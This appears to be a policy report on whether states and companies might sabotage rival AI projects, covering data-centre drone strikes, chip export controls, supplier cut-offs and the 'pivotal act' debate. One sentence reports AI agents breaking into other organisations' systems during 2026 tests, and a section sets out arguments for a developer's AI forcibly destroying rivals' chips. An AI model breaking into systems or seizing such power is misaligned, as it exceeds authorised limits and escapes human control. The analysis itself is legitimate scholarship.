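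Official estimates of the delay differed widely. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, first estimated a few months, according to press reports. In early July a Pentagon spokesman said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could start enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates are not fully comparable, since restarting a few centrifuges takes much less time than rebuilding a whole industry.

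The strikes destroyed much of what outsiders could see of Iran's nuclear programme, but they made the rest harder to monitor. The greatest uncertainty was the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. This was enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, and small enough to move. Inspectors could not check where it was because Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July.

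The strikes also failed to settle the conflict, and eight months later the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again. If the main gain from an attack is time, the attacker needs a plan for using it.

### What the datasets show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compared pairs of countries from 1941 to 2000 and recorded every case they could find in which one attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the other's nuclear facilities. Countries were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two had fought before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests were far apart.

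By these measures, the United States has more reason to consider attacking Chinese AI than Chinese leaders' fears alone would suggest, because China is highly autocratic and the two countries' interests diverge. They last fought each other on a large scale in the Korean War. But the study counts both the American debate of 1964 and the bombing of Osirak, so its results are a better guide to who considers an attack than to who launches one. Many of the actual attacks took place during existing wars. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s, and American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991.

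Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) covers 210 cases in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. The target fully complied in about 41 percent of them, a little above the 35 percent average from the review that Biddle cites. Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) argues that very strong states' threats often fail because weak targets expect further demands if they give in. This is the assurance problem again, and it would apply especially strongly to a country about to gain a powerful AI.

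Nuclear weapons do not seem to help with such demands. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) found that threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, against 32 percent for other states. Both rates are lower than 41 percent because the paper uses a stricter definition of success, excluding cases where the threatener had to use significant force. Nuclear states may pick harder disputes, so the gap does not prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but statistical checks for this kind of selection still showed no nuclear advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things from others, and that the consequences of using them over a limited demand would be too severe for the threat to be believable. A nuclear threat meant to make a rival stop training an AI system would have both problems.

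Cyber operations have an even weaker record. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness 2018) examined 192 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that only 11, about 6 percent, led to a visible concession. The concessions usually came when the attacker was also using other kinds of pressure. Many of the operations were espionage, which may not demand anything, so the figure understates how often a deliberate cyber threat might succeed. Even so, the findings offer little support for the hope that mild cyberattacks would persuade a government to abandon a major project.

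All these figures leave out threats that worked without being voiced, because a state that never starts a programme for fear of attack does not appear in a list of crises. The datasets therefore test compellence much better than deterrence, and the most favourable evidence for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if it exists, would be the hardest to collect.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three "availability zones" in the UAE went offline. Each zone consists of one or more data centres, physically separate from the other zones so that one zone can fail without taking down the rest.

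The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to put out the fires caused further damage. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region had outages. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an early account, described the disruption as localised and limited and reported progress on repairs in the UAE.

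On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies whose sites in the region they might attack, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42. Within about a day, a strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain again, according to a Financial Times source cited in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). In April, the loss of a second zone took Amazon's whole Bahrain cloud region offline.

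IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reports that the Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle site in Dubai and "destroyed" the Amazon site in Bahrain. Nobody could verify this at the time. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the first, and Iranian statements are unreliable evidence of the damage.

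Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that Amazon said in September it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Amazon was still repairing the other two UAE zones and did not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027. If the Bahrain region is still offline then, the outage will have lasted about nine months.

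Most customers lost much less time than that. Amazon had advised them to move to other regions after the March attack, and most had moved before Bahrain went down, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. An attack can therefore disable a data centre for much longer than it interrupts the customers' work. An AI developer with spare chips elsewhere and a recent copy of its model could also move, although a training run that needs tens of thousands of connected chips is harder to relocate than a bank's records.

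Iran had not carried out its threat to strike Stargate UAE by June, according to Help Net Security. It had threatened to strike if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, so the threat may have worked, the condition may never have been met, or Iran may have been bluffing. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September the UAE was considering underground halls and its own air defences for the wider campus, and cites two sources who said the most sensitive data might go inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

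### Was relative AI capability a motive?

Iran's stated reasons for the strikes mentioned AI. In a statement quoted by Quartz, the Revolutionary Guards accused American technology and AI companies of designing and tracking targets for assassination. An Iranian news agency said the strike on Bahrain was meant to establish how such data centres supported the enemy's armed forces. American forces had reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence work during the war. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) adds that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

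These complaints are about an enemy's use of AI in a current war, whereas a preventive attack would be driven by fear of a rival's future models. The list of 18 companies also suggests that slowing frontier AI was not the aim, since it included Boeing, Tesla and the bank JP Morgan but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The Amazon sites were general cloud facilities, and almost all the largest American AI data centres are in the United States, beyond the reach of Iranian drones.

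Range and value better explain Iran's choice of targets. RUSI suggests three motives that may have worked together: harming the Gulf states and American companies, learning about or damaging military systems, and disrupting daily life. It thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the sites held American or Israeli military work. Stargate UAE also fits this explanation because it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already come under Iranian attack.

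A later threat came closer to a demand about AI itself. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and told governments and companies in the region to give no money, land or energy to AI or data firms that helped in attacks on Iran. Full compliance would have reduced the computing power available to American developers. But EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that construction on more than $100 billion of projects had generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Some projects were late, mostly because of supply problems, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. So far the threat seems to have failed, as many compellent threats do.

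The law on these attacks differs from the law on starting a war. Once states are fighting, an attacker may hit a military target if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Iran's Mehr News Agency argued that a data centre loses its civilian immunity when it serves both economic and military purposes. RUSI agrees that such a site can be a lawful target under certain conditions, but notes that an attacker can rarely tell what is running there. Cloud companies do not publish customer lists, and work can move between sites within moments. Lost data and broken payment systems also count as civilian harm.

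### Yandex's supercomputers

Ukraine's attacks in October 2026 hit equipment much more closely tied to AI development. On 8 October, drones shut down a data centre at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and develops its own AI models. The site housed two of the company's supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Two more attacks followed within days. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine had by then hit half of the company's six data centres in Russia.

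The known damage to the Gulf and Russian sites is as follows.

| Site | Attack in 2026 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE | 1 March | Data in one zone lost for good; two other zones still under repair in September |
| Amazon, Bahrain | 1 March and about 1 April | Whole region offline since April; next update due in early 2027 |
| Yandex, Sasovo | 8 October | Complete shutdown of a site with two supercomputers |
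| Yandex, Kaluga | 9 October | Partial shutdown |
| Yandex, Vladimir | 11 October | Complete shutdown of a site with the third supercomputer |

President Zelensky described the Kaluga attack as a "tit-for-tat response" after Russia had struck Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites during the previous month, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Both countries had already been attacking refineries, ports and warehouses. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* cites Meduza's caution that the drones at Sasovo may have been aimed at a neighbouring industrial plant, which is said to include a foundry for the defence industry.

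Some reports nevertheless said the attacks had set back Russian AI. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises an investigation by T-invariant, a Russian opposition outlet, which claims that all three supercomputers are out of action. The data centres were cooled with outside air, so soot from the fires got into the servers and caused short circuits. T-invariant estimates cleaning could take up to six months, and replacing the damaged Nvidia A100 chips would take years because of sanctions.

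These estimates should be treated with caution. Yandex would not say whether the attacks had affected the supercomputers, though it admitted that it did not yet know whether Sasovo would reopen. The machines were also old. Chervonenkis, the most powerful, ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but had since fallen to between 101st and 200th. Losing them could hurt Yandex badly but barely change Russia's already weak position against the United States or China.

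The long delay is explained by the fact that Yandex cannot easily buy replacement chips, and each further attack leaves it fewer sites to move work to. Amazon, by contrast, can order new servers and meanwhile send its customers to dozens of other regions. One Russian start-up could not reach its backup because that was in Yandex's cloud as well. A modest drone attack may therefore do lasting harm to a developer whose supply of chips is already cut off. This agrees with the modelled result that attacks on supply cause longer delays than attacks on existing chips.

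### How far the precedents carry over

In 1964 the United States decided not to attack China's nuclear programme, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. This suggests that the two countries would show restraint today. But the officials who argued for restraint, including Robert Johnson, also believed that a Chinese bomb would change little. A government convinced that a rival's superintelligence would end its independence would use the same reasoning to justify an attack.

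Osirak was a single reactor from a foreign supplier, and no frontier AI project has a part that is as hard to replace, except perhaps its source of chips. Iraq's reaction to the attack is probably more applicable to AI, though not equally to every country. Iraq could speed up its programme so much because it had been making little effort before. American and Chinese developers are already spending heavily, so they would have less room to speed up after an attack. An attack could still push their work under military control, as the strike model's author argues.

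Stuxnet shows that careful saboteurs can damage even a protected site for months without starting a war. AI projects may be easier to sabotage covertly, since training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. But the damage would be harder to judge, because nobody publishes independent counts of failed training runs. Outsiders could estimate Iran's losses because IAEA inspectors regularly counted its centrifuges. Without similar information, an attacker might not know whether to stop, repeat the operation or escalate.

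Iran's missing uranium is the most worrying parallel from 2025. The stockpile would have fitted in a few vehicles, and a model's weights are even easier to move because they can be copied to another country before the first missile arrives. Copying also leaves the original weights in place, so an inspector could not detect a stolen or hidden copy by checking for missing stock, as they could with uranium.

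Attacks by Iran and Ukraine show that cheap drones can put large data centres out of action for months. Both countries attacked during wars that had other causes, and neither was trying to stop a rival from pulling ahead in AI. Much of the risk of an attack is that it could start a war, and a government that is already fighting has already taken on most of that risk. US advisers reasoned similarly in 1964 when they kept open the option of bombing China's nuclear sites if fighting broke out over something else. For the United States and China, a conflict over Taiwan is therefore more likely to lead to attacks on data centres than a training run in peacetime.

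## Can suppliers or competing companies shut off a rival's AI?

Sanctions may make it harder for Yandex to recover from Ukraine's drone attacks. Even without an attack, a supplier can harm an AI developer by refusing to sell, repair or rent what the developer needs. The harm depends on how much the developer relies on the supplier and how soon it can find another.

### Control of a hub

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, challenge the view that globalisation spreads power out. Many global networks grow unevenly, leaving a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can use it against others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

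The state can use the hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to deny access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. They add that the state needs suitable institutions at home as well as legal authority over the hub. For AI, the most important of these institutions are probably the export-control laws that let officials give orders to private companies.

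One case is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Iran was under several other pressures, so it is hard to say how much the cut-off contributed to that decision. Russia began building its own system in 2014, when Western politicians talked of disconnecting Russian banks too.

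A simple calculation shows why such preparations matter. Suppose a customer loses h for each month without supplies, needs m months to find a substitute, and has a stock that will last s months. Refusing the supplier's demand costs it

h(m − s).

The customer does better by giving in if the demand would cost it less than refusing. With invented values of h = 5, m = 12 and s = 0, refusal costs 60, so the customer should accept a demand that costs 40. Suppose the threat then leads it to keep a three-month stock, which raises s to 3, and to start work with a second supplier, which cuts m to 10. Refusal now costs only 35, so the customer should reject the same demand. The formula assumes that the customer trusts the supplier to resume deliveries. It also leaves out the supplier's lost sales, which limit how long the supplier will want to continue a cut-off.

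### What suppliers can withhold

AI developers depend on at least four kinds of supplier, and the effects of a cut-off differ a great deal between them.

| Supply | Who depends on whom | When a cut-off hurts | How dependence falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Most developers, on American designers such as Nvidia and on TSMC's factories in Taiwan | Over months or years, as competitors install newer chips | Stockpiles, smuggling, home-grown chips |
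| Chipmaking tools | Chip factories, on a few Dutch, Japanese and American firms | Within months for repairs, over years for new machines | New toolmakers, slowly |
| Cloud services | Developers with too few chips, on the owners of data centres | At once | Other providers, or buying chips |
| Model access | Makers of AI products, on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic | At once | Other models, including downloadable ones |

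A ban on chip sales cannot stop a training run that is already under way, because the installed chips keep working. But it can still set a country back, by 16 to 27 months in the earlier hypothetical example, where the country lost 90 percent of its new chips. A real ban on sales to China would probably block a smaller share, since China also gets chips from smugglers and from its own designers, led by Huawei.

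The United States has also found it hard to keep to a ban. In January 2026, American officials stopped refusing licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China by default and began to judge each case separately, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But approved chips are not necessarily delivered, and Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to an August company statement cited in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

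Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that shutting his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in it, but it is consistent with the formula, since a larger Huawei would shorten the time China needs to find a substitute. The counterargument is that China would build up Huawei anyway, and that selling China Nvidia chips in the meantime strengthens its AI.

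Companies that make chipmaking tools have more durable power. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. But Chinese factories have many older ASML machines, which need spare parts and servicing. A ban on maintenance would therefore reduce existing production, while a ban on sales only limits growth. In 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded, though nobody has tested this in a crisis.

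China also controls hubs, including most of the world's processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. After it restricted exports in April 2025, some foreign car factories ran short of magnets and paused production. It announced much wider controls in October, then suspended them for a year when the United States agreed to suspend some of its own export restrictions. China used this chokepoint fairly successfully, but doing so gave other countries a reason to pay for new mines and refineries.

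A cloud company can act much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner with Russian shareholders, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued, moved its email to an Indian provider, and had its Microsoft services back within about a week. An AI developer would find it harder to switch providers, since few have thousands of connected chips to spare.

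Chinese companies rent American chips in Southeast Asia, and Washington has begun to restrict this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents out more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Data centre operators therefore have to choose between large Chinese customers and an easy supply of new chips.

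### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The main weakness of a sales ban is that it cannot stop work already under way, but a maker that could switch off its chips remotely could do so. China raised this possibility in 2025 over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The chip was already part of a larger bargain. The US government had restricted H20 sales in April of that year and agreed in July to allow them again, a reversal that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets.

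On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20 chip and submit documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had either function.

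Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. Its chief security officer then argued in a blog post that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Anyone who discovers a backdoor can use it, so a switch meant for Washington could also let a criminal or a foreign spy disable American data centres.

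Nvidia's denial is plausible, since a secret shut-off switch would ruin its business abroad if anyone found it. Beijing also had reason to cast doubt on the H20, because it was promoting Chinese alternatives. But customers cannot easily inspect every part of a chip and its software, and the suspicion weakened Nvidia's position whether or not a switch existed. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reportedly asked some suppliers to pause work on it.

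### What the American bills would require

Lawmakers did make the calls that China cited. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. Smugglers move chips through many countries and companies, and the bureau that enforces export controls has too few resources to follow them.

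The bill would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track chips: inspections of data centres, signed statements from companies, and "pings", in which the chip reports where it is.

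A server at a known location can limit how far away a chip could be by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Beijing would need at least about 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, some 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply alone is weak evidence that a chip is far away, since network congestion also causes delays.

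The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

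Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the bill's location checks would let officials find diverted chips but not disable them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that an early draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left milder forms of control, such as slowing a chip down, for later study.

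Foster has long wanted something stronger than the Chip Security Act. Reuters reported in 2025 that his original plan would also have kept chips from starting up without a proper licence. He now intends to introduce a separate bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before it connected. A government could then stop a rival's chips by refusing to renew their licences, and could restore them just as easily. In Farrell and Newman's terms, this bill would create a chokepoint, whereas the Chip Security Act would create a panopticon.

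Chinese officials may not trust this distinction, because a later law or software update could turn the first system into the second. A licence requirement would also have little effect on chips that already lack it. If Chinese companies avoided the new chips, as they were told to avoid the H20, the switch would give Washington control over few Chinese computers.

The bills gained support in November 2026 after reports that American intelligence considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, to be a Chinese asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). China denies this and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The AI Overwatch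 Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing chipmaking equipment for China.

None of the three measures was law by 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple passing at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

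### Companies that cut each other off

AI companies have already withdrawn access to their models from competitors. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf makes AI coding software, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. The sale to OpenAI fell through. Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf's users soon had Claude again.

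That September, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from countries where it does not offer its models, such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. It said these companies could be required to share data with their governments or help their intelligence services, and could use Claude to improve competing models. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, quickly offered to help Claude users switch to its own model.

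OpenAI made the most public threat. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner.

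Cursor did not depend heavily on OpenAI. Its chief executive said OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of its traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could also have kept using those models in Cursor with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

Cursor had also built one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Moonshot could refuse to publish its next model, but it cannot shut off a copy that someone has downloaded.

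OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the November cut-off date, and on 2 December the two sides announced a new agreement, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept access to OpenAI's models and gained its more capable Astra models. OpenAI got stronger protections over how its customer uses the models and what they produce.

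### Coercion, competition or security?

Like an export control, a cut-off is coercive if the supplier would lift it in return for something. By this test, the Windsurf case looks mainly like competition. Anthropic made no public demand, and it had good commercial reasons not to support a product that its main competitor was about to own. Anthropic restored access after the ownership changed, but there is no sign that it was trying to block the sale.

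Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership is closer to a security measure than to a coercive threat. It applies to a whole class of customers, and Anthropic demands nothing from them, though a company could escape the rule by changing owners. The rule also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because Claude is harder for competitors to copy if they cannot use it.

The Cursor case started similarly but ended as a bargain. OpenAI gave a reason and a date in its notice but made no demand. The date still worked as a deadline, since SpaceX knew what it would lose and when. OpenAI got better terms, but it is unclear whether the threat produced them. Musk said he couldn't care less about losing the models, and OpenAI also had something to gain from keeping a popular outlet for them. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the original decision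 as competition, because it would have helped Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.

None of these companies tried to stop a competitor from building advanced AI, and withholding a model probably would not have stopped one, because a large developer has its own models. Losing its chips or its cloud provider would harm it much more.

### Why companies rarely threaten sabotage

American companies can generally refuse to sell to another company, within the limits of contracts and competition law. But under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a person who deliberately damages another company's computers can face up to ten years in prison for a first offence, and threatening such damage to extort something is a separate crime. A threat also leaves evidence, because a company's managers would have to tell a competitor what they wanted, and the competitor could take the message to the police.

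Companies also share much of what a saboteur might attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on chips that TSMC makes, rent computers from some of the same cloud companies, and have Microsoft and Nvidia among their investors. Damage to a shared data centre could hurt the attacker as well as the target, and a software flaw that lets one company into a competitor's systems may well exist in its own systems too.

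A developer also depends on governments for export licences, permits for power plants and data centres, and often large contracts, and a government can shut a developer down. Attacking a foreign competitor would be less risky for a company if its own government approved, but the attack would then be closer to an act of state. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, with no known coercive aim.

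These restraints could weaken if a company thought its AI would soon put it beyond the reach of the law. They also work less well on a company that believes a competitor is about to cause a catastrophe.

### The "pivotal act"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument that one AI developer should stop all the others. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that the first group with a powerful AGI it could control would have to carry out a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroyed the world. His example was an AI that burned all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He used it to show how much power such an act would need and did not recommend it.

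The reasoning is that restraint by careful developers does not protect anyone from careless ones. If there were a 5 percent chance each year that some developer lost control of a dangerous AI, the chance of going 20 years without that happening would be only about 36 percent. A developer able to end that risk might think it wrong to wait.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2022 that a company's intention to shut down rivals by force does harm long before the company can act on it. He argued that other developers and governments have good reason to fear such a company, so they will race harder and cooperate less. He preferred that outside institutions enforce limits on dangerous AI. Paul Christiano, another researcher, thought forcibly shutting down rivals was misguided because AI that people can control could reduce the danger gradually, by helping with safety research and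 demonstrating the risks convincingly, without any single decisive act.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors can each take a drastic step alone, the one that most overestimates the step's benefits is the most likely to take it. If ten developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a pivotal act was necessary, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 65 percent.

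A pivotal act would also closely resemble the bid for dominance that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" for a position in which one state could impose its will on its rivals, and a company that could destroy every other developer's chips would have much of that power. A rival government that learned of the plan would have a strong reason to sabotage the company first, even if it believed the company meant well.

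Hendrycks and colleagues recall an older version of the argument, made by the philosopher Bertrand Russell when the United States was the only nuclear power. He proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war. This is only weak evidence against drastic action, because they came close to war more than once. Supporters of a pivotal act would add that a government can decide not to fire a missile, but nobody could make that decision for an AI outside human control.

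In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an international ban on large training runs. He said governments should enforce it, if necessary by bombing data centres that broke the rules.

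## What could reduce the incentive to attack?

A ban that governments enforce by bombing would leave them preparing to attack each other's data centres. Other proposals try to make such attacks less attractive. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts them into three strategies: protecting AI projects, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival.

Under the earlier condition, sabotage is worthwhile if qTL > K, and each strategy changes a different term. Protection lowers q, the chance of success, and spare capacity shortens T, the delay. The threat of retaliation raises K, the cost to the attacker. Reassurance lowers L, the value the attacker puts on each year of delay. If T is 3, L is 0.4 and K is 0.5, an attack needs about a 42 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. Doubling K raises that threshold to 83 percent, and so does raising K by half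 while cutting L by a quarter. Modest progress on two strategies could therefore reduce the incentive to attack as much as a very severe threat.

### Protecting AI projects

The owner of an AI project can shoot down incoming missiles, hide the real target among decoys, harden the target, or build enough spare capacity to carry on after losing a site. Hardening means thick walls for buildings, defences against hackers for software, and protection from assassins and bribes for staff.

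Mueller sees two main drawbacks to protection. The owner has to pay for it in advance, even if no one attacks, and much of it slows the owner's own AI work. An AI project also has so many weak points that protecting most of them may achieve little, because the attacker can target one of the unprotected ones.

Protection also does little against attacks that involve very little loss for the attacker. A cyberattack that would gain the attacker four months at a loss of only 0.005 is worth trying even with a 4 percent chance of success. Mueller's first strategy includes destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them, but that carries the same risk of war that protection is supposed to reduce.

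RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, relies mainly on protection. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster whichever country reaches AGI first, not to win the race or slow it down.

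Defenses against AI-enabled weapons could matter as much as resilience. A country that can defend itself against a rival's AI has less to fear from falling behind, so it has less reason to attack.

### Is a hardened data centre dangerous?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), governments would refrain from fortifying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. Most cities in both countries therefore stayed exposed to retaliation. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

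The treaty let both countries harden their missile silos. The one American missile-defense site it allowed protected silos in North Dakota, while the Soviet site protected Moscow. Strategists generally thought protected missiles made war less likely, because a government that knows its missiles will survive doesn't have to fire them early in a crisis.

The dispute over data centres is partly about whether they resemble cities or missile silos. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a data centre like a city, whose exposure restrains its owner, while Frelinger and Mueller treat it more like a silo, whose exposure tempts the other side to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr makes the related criticism that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a standing threat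 to attack first.

The comparison with cities is right if the first superintelligence could disarm every other country, because its owner could then finish building it behind strong defences and never face retaliation. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive. If so, a protected data centre gives its owner no such power, and protection mostly removes a tempting target. Fearon's argument is persuasive for AGI at roughly human level, which makes the case for protection stronger in the near term. The American government also could not easily keep the country's AI industry vulnerable, even if it wanted to. Mueller notes that the industry is large, has many spare parts and belongs mostly to private firms.

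But hardening a project can be dangerous while it is under way, even if the finished result is not. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a project is a serious threat, and expects to know within a year. Attempting sabotage would lose the rival 0.1 and have an even chance of working. If the threat is real, success would gain three years worth 0.4 each, so the expected gain is 0.6. Sabotage now is worth 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.08. Waiting a year and attacking only if the threat is real is worth 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.15, so the rival waits.

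If the owner announces that the project will be inside a mountain by then, which would cut a later attack's chance of success to 10 percent, waiting is worth only 0.3 × (0.12 − 0.1) = 0.006. The rival now does better by attacking at once.

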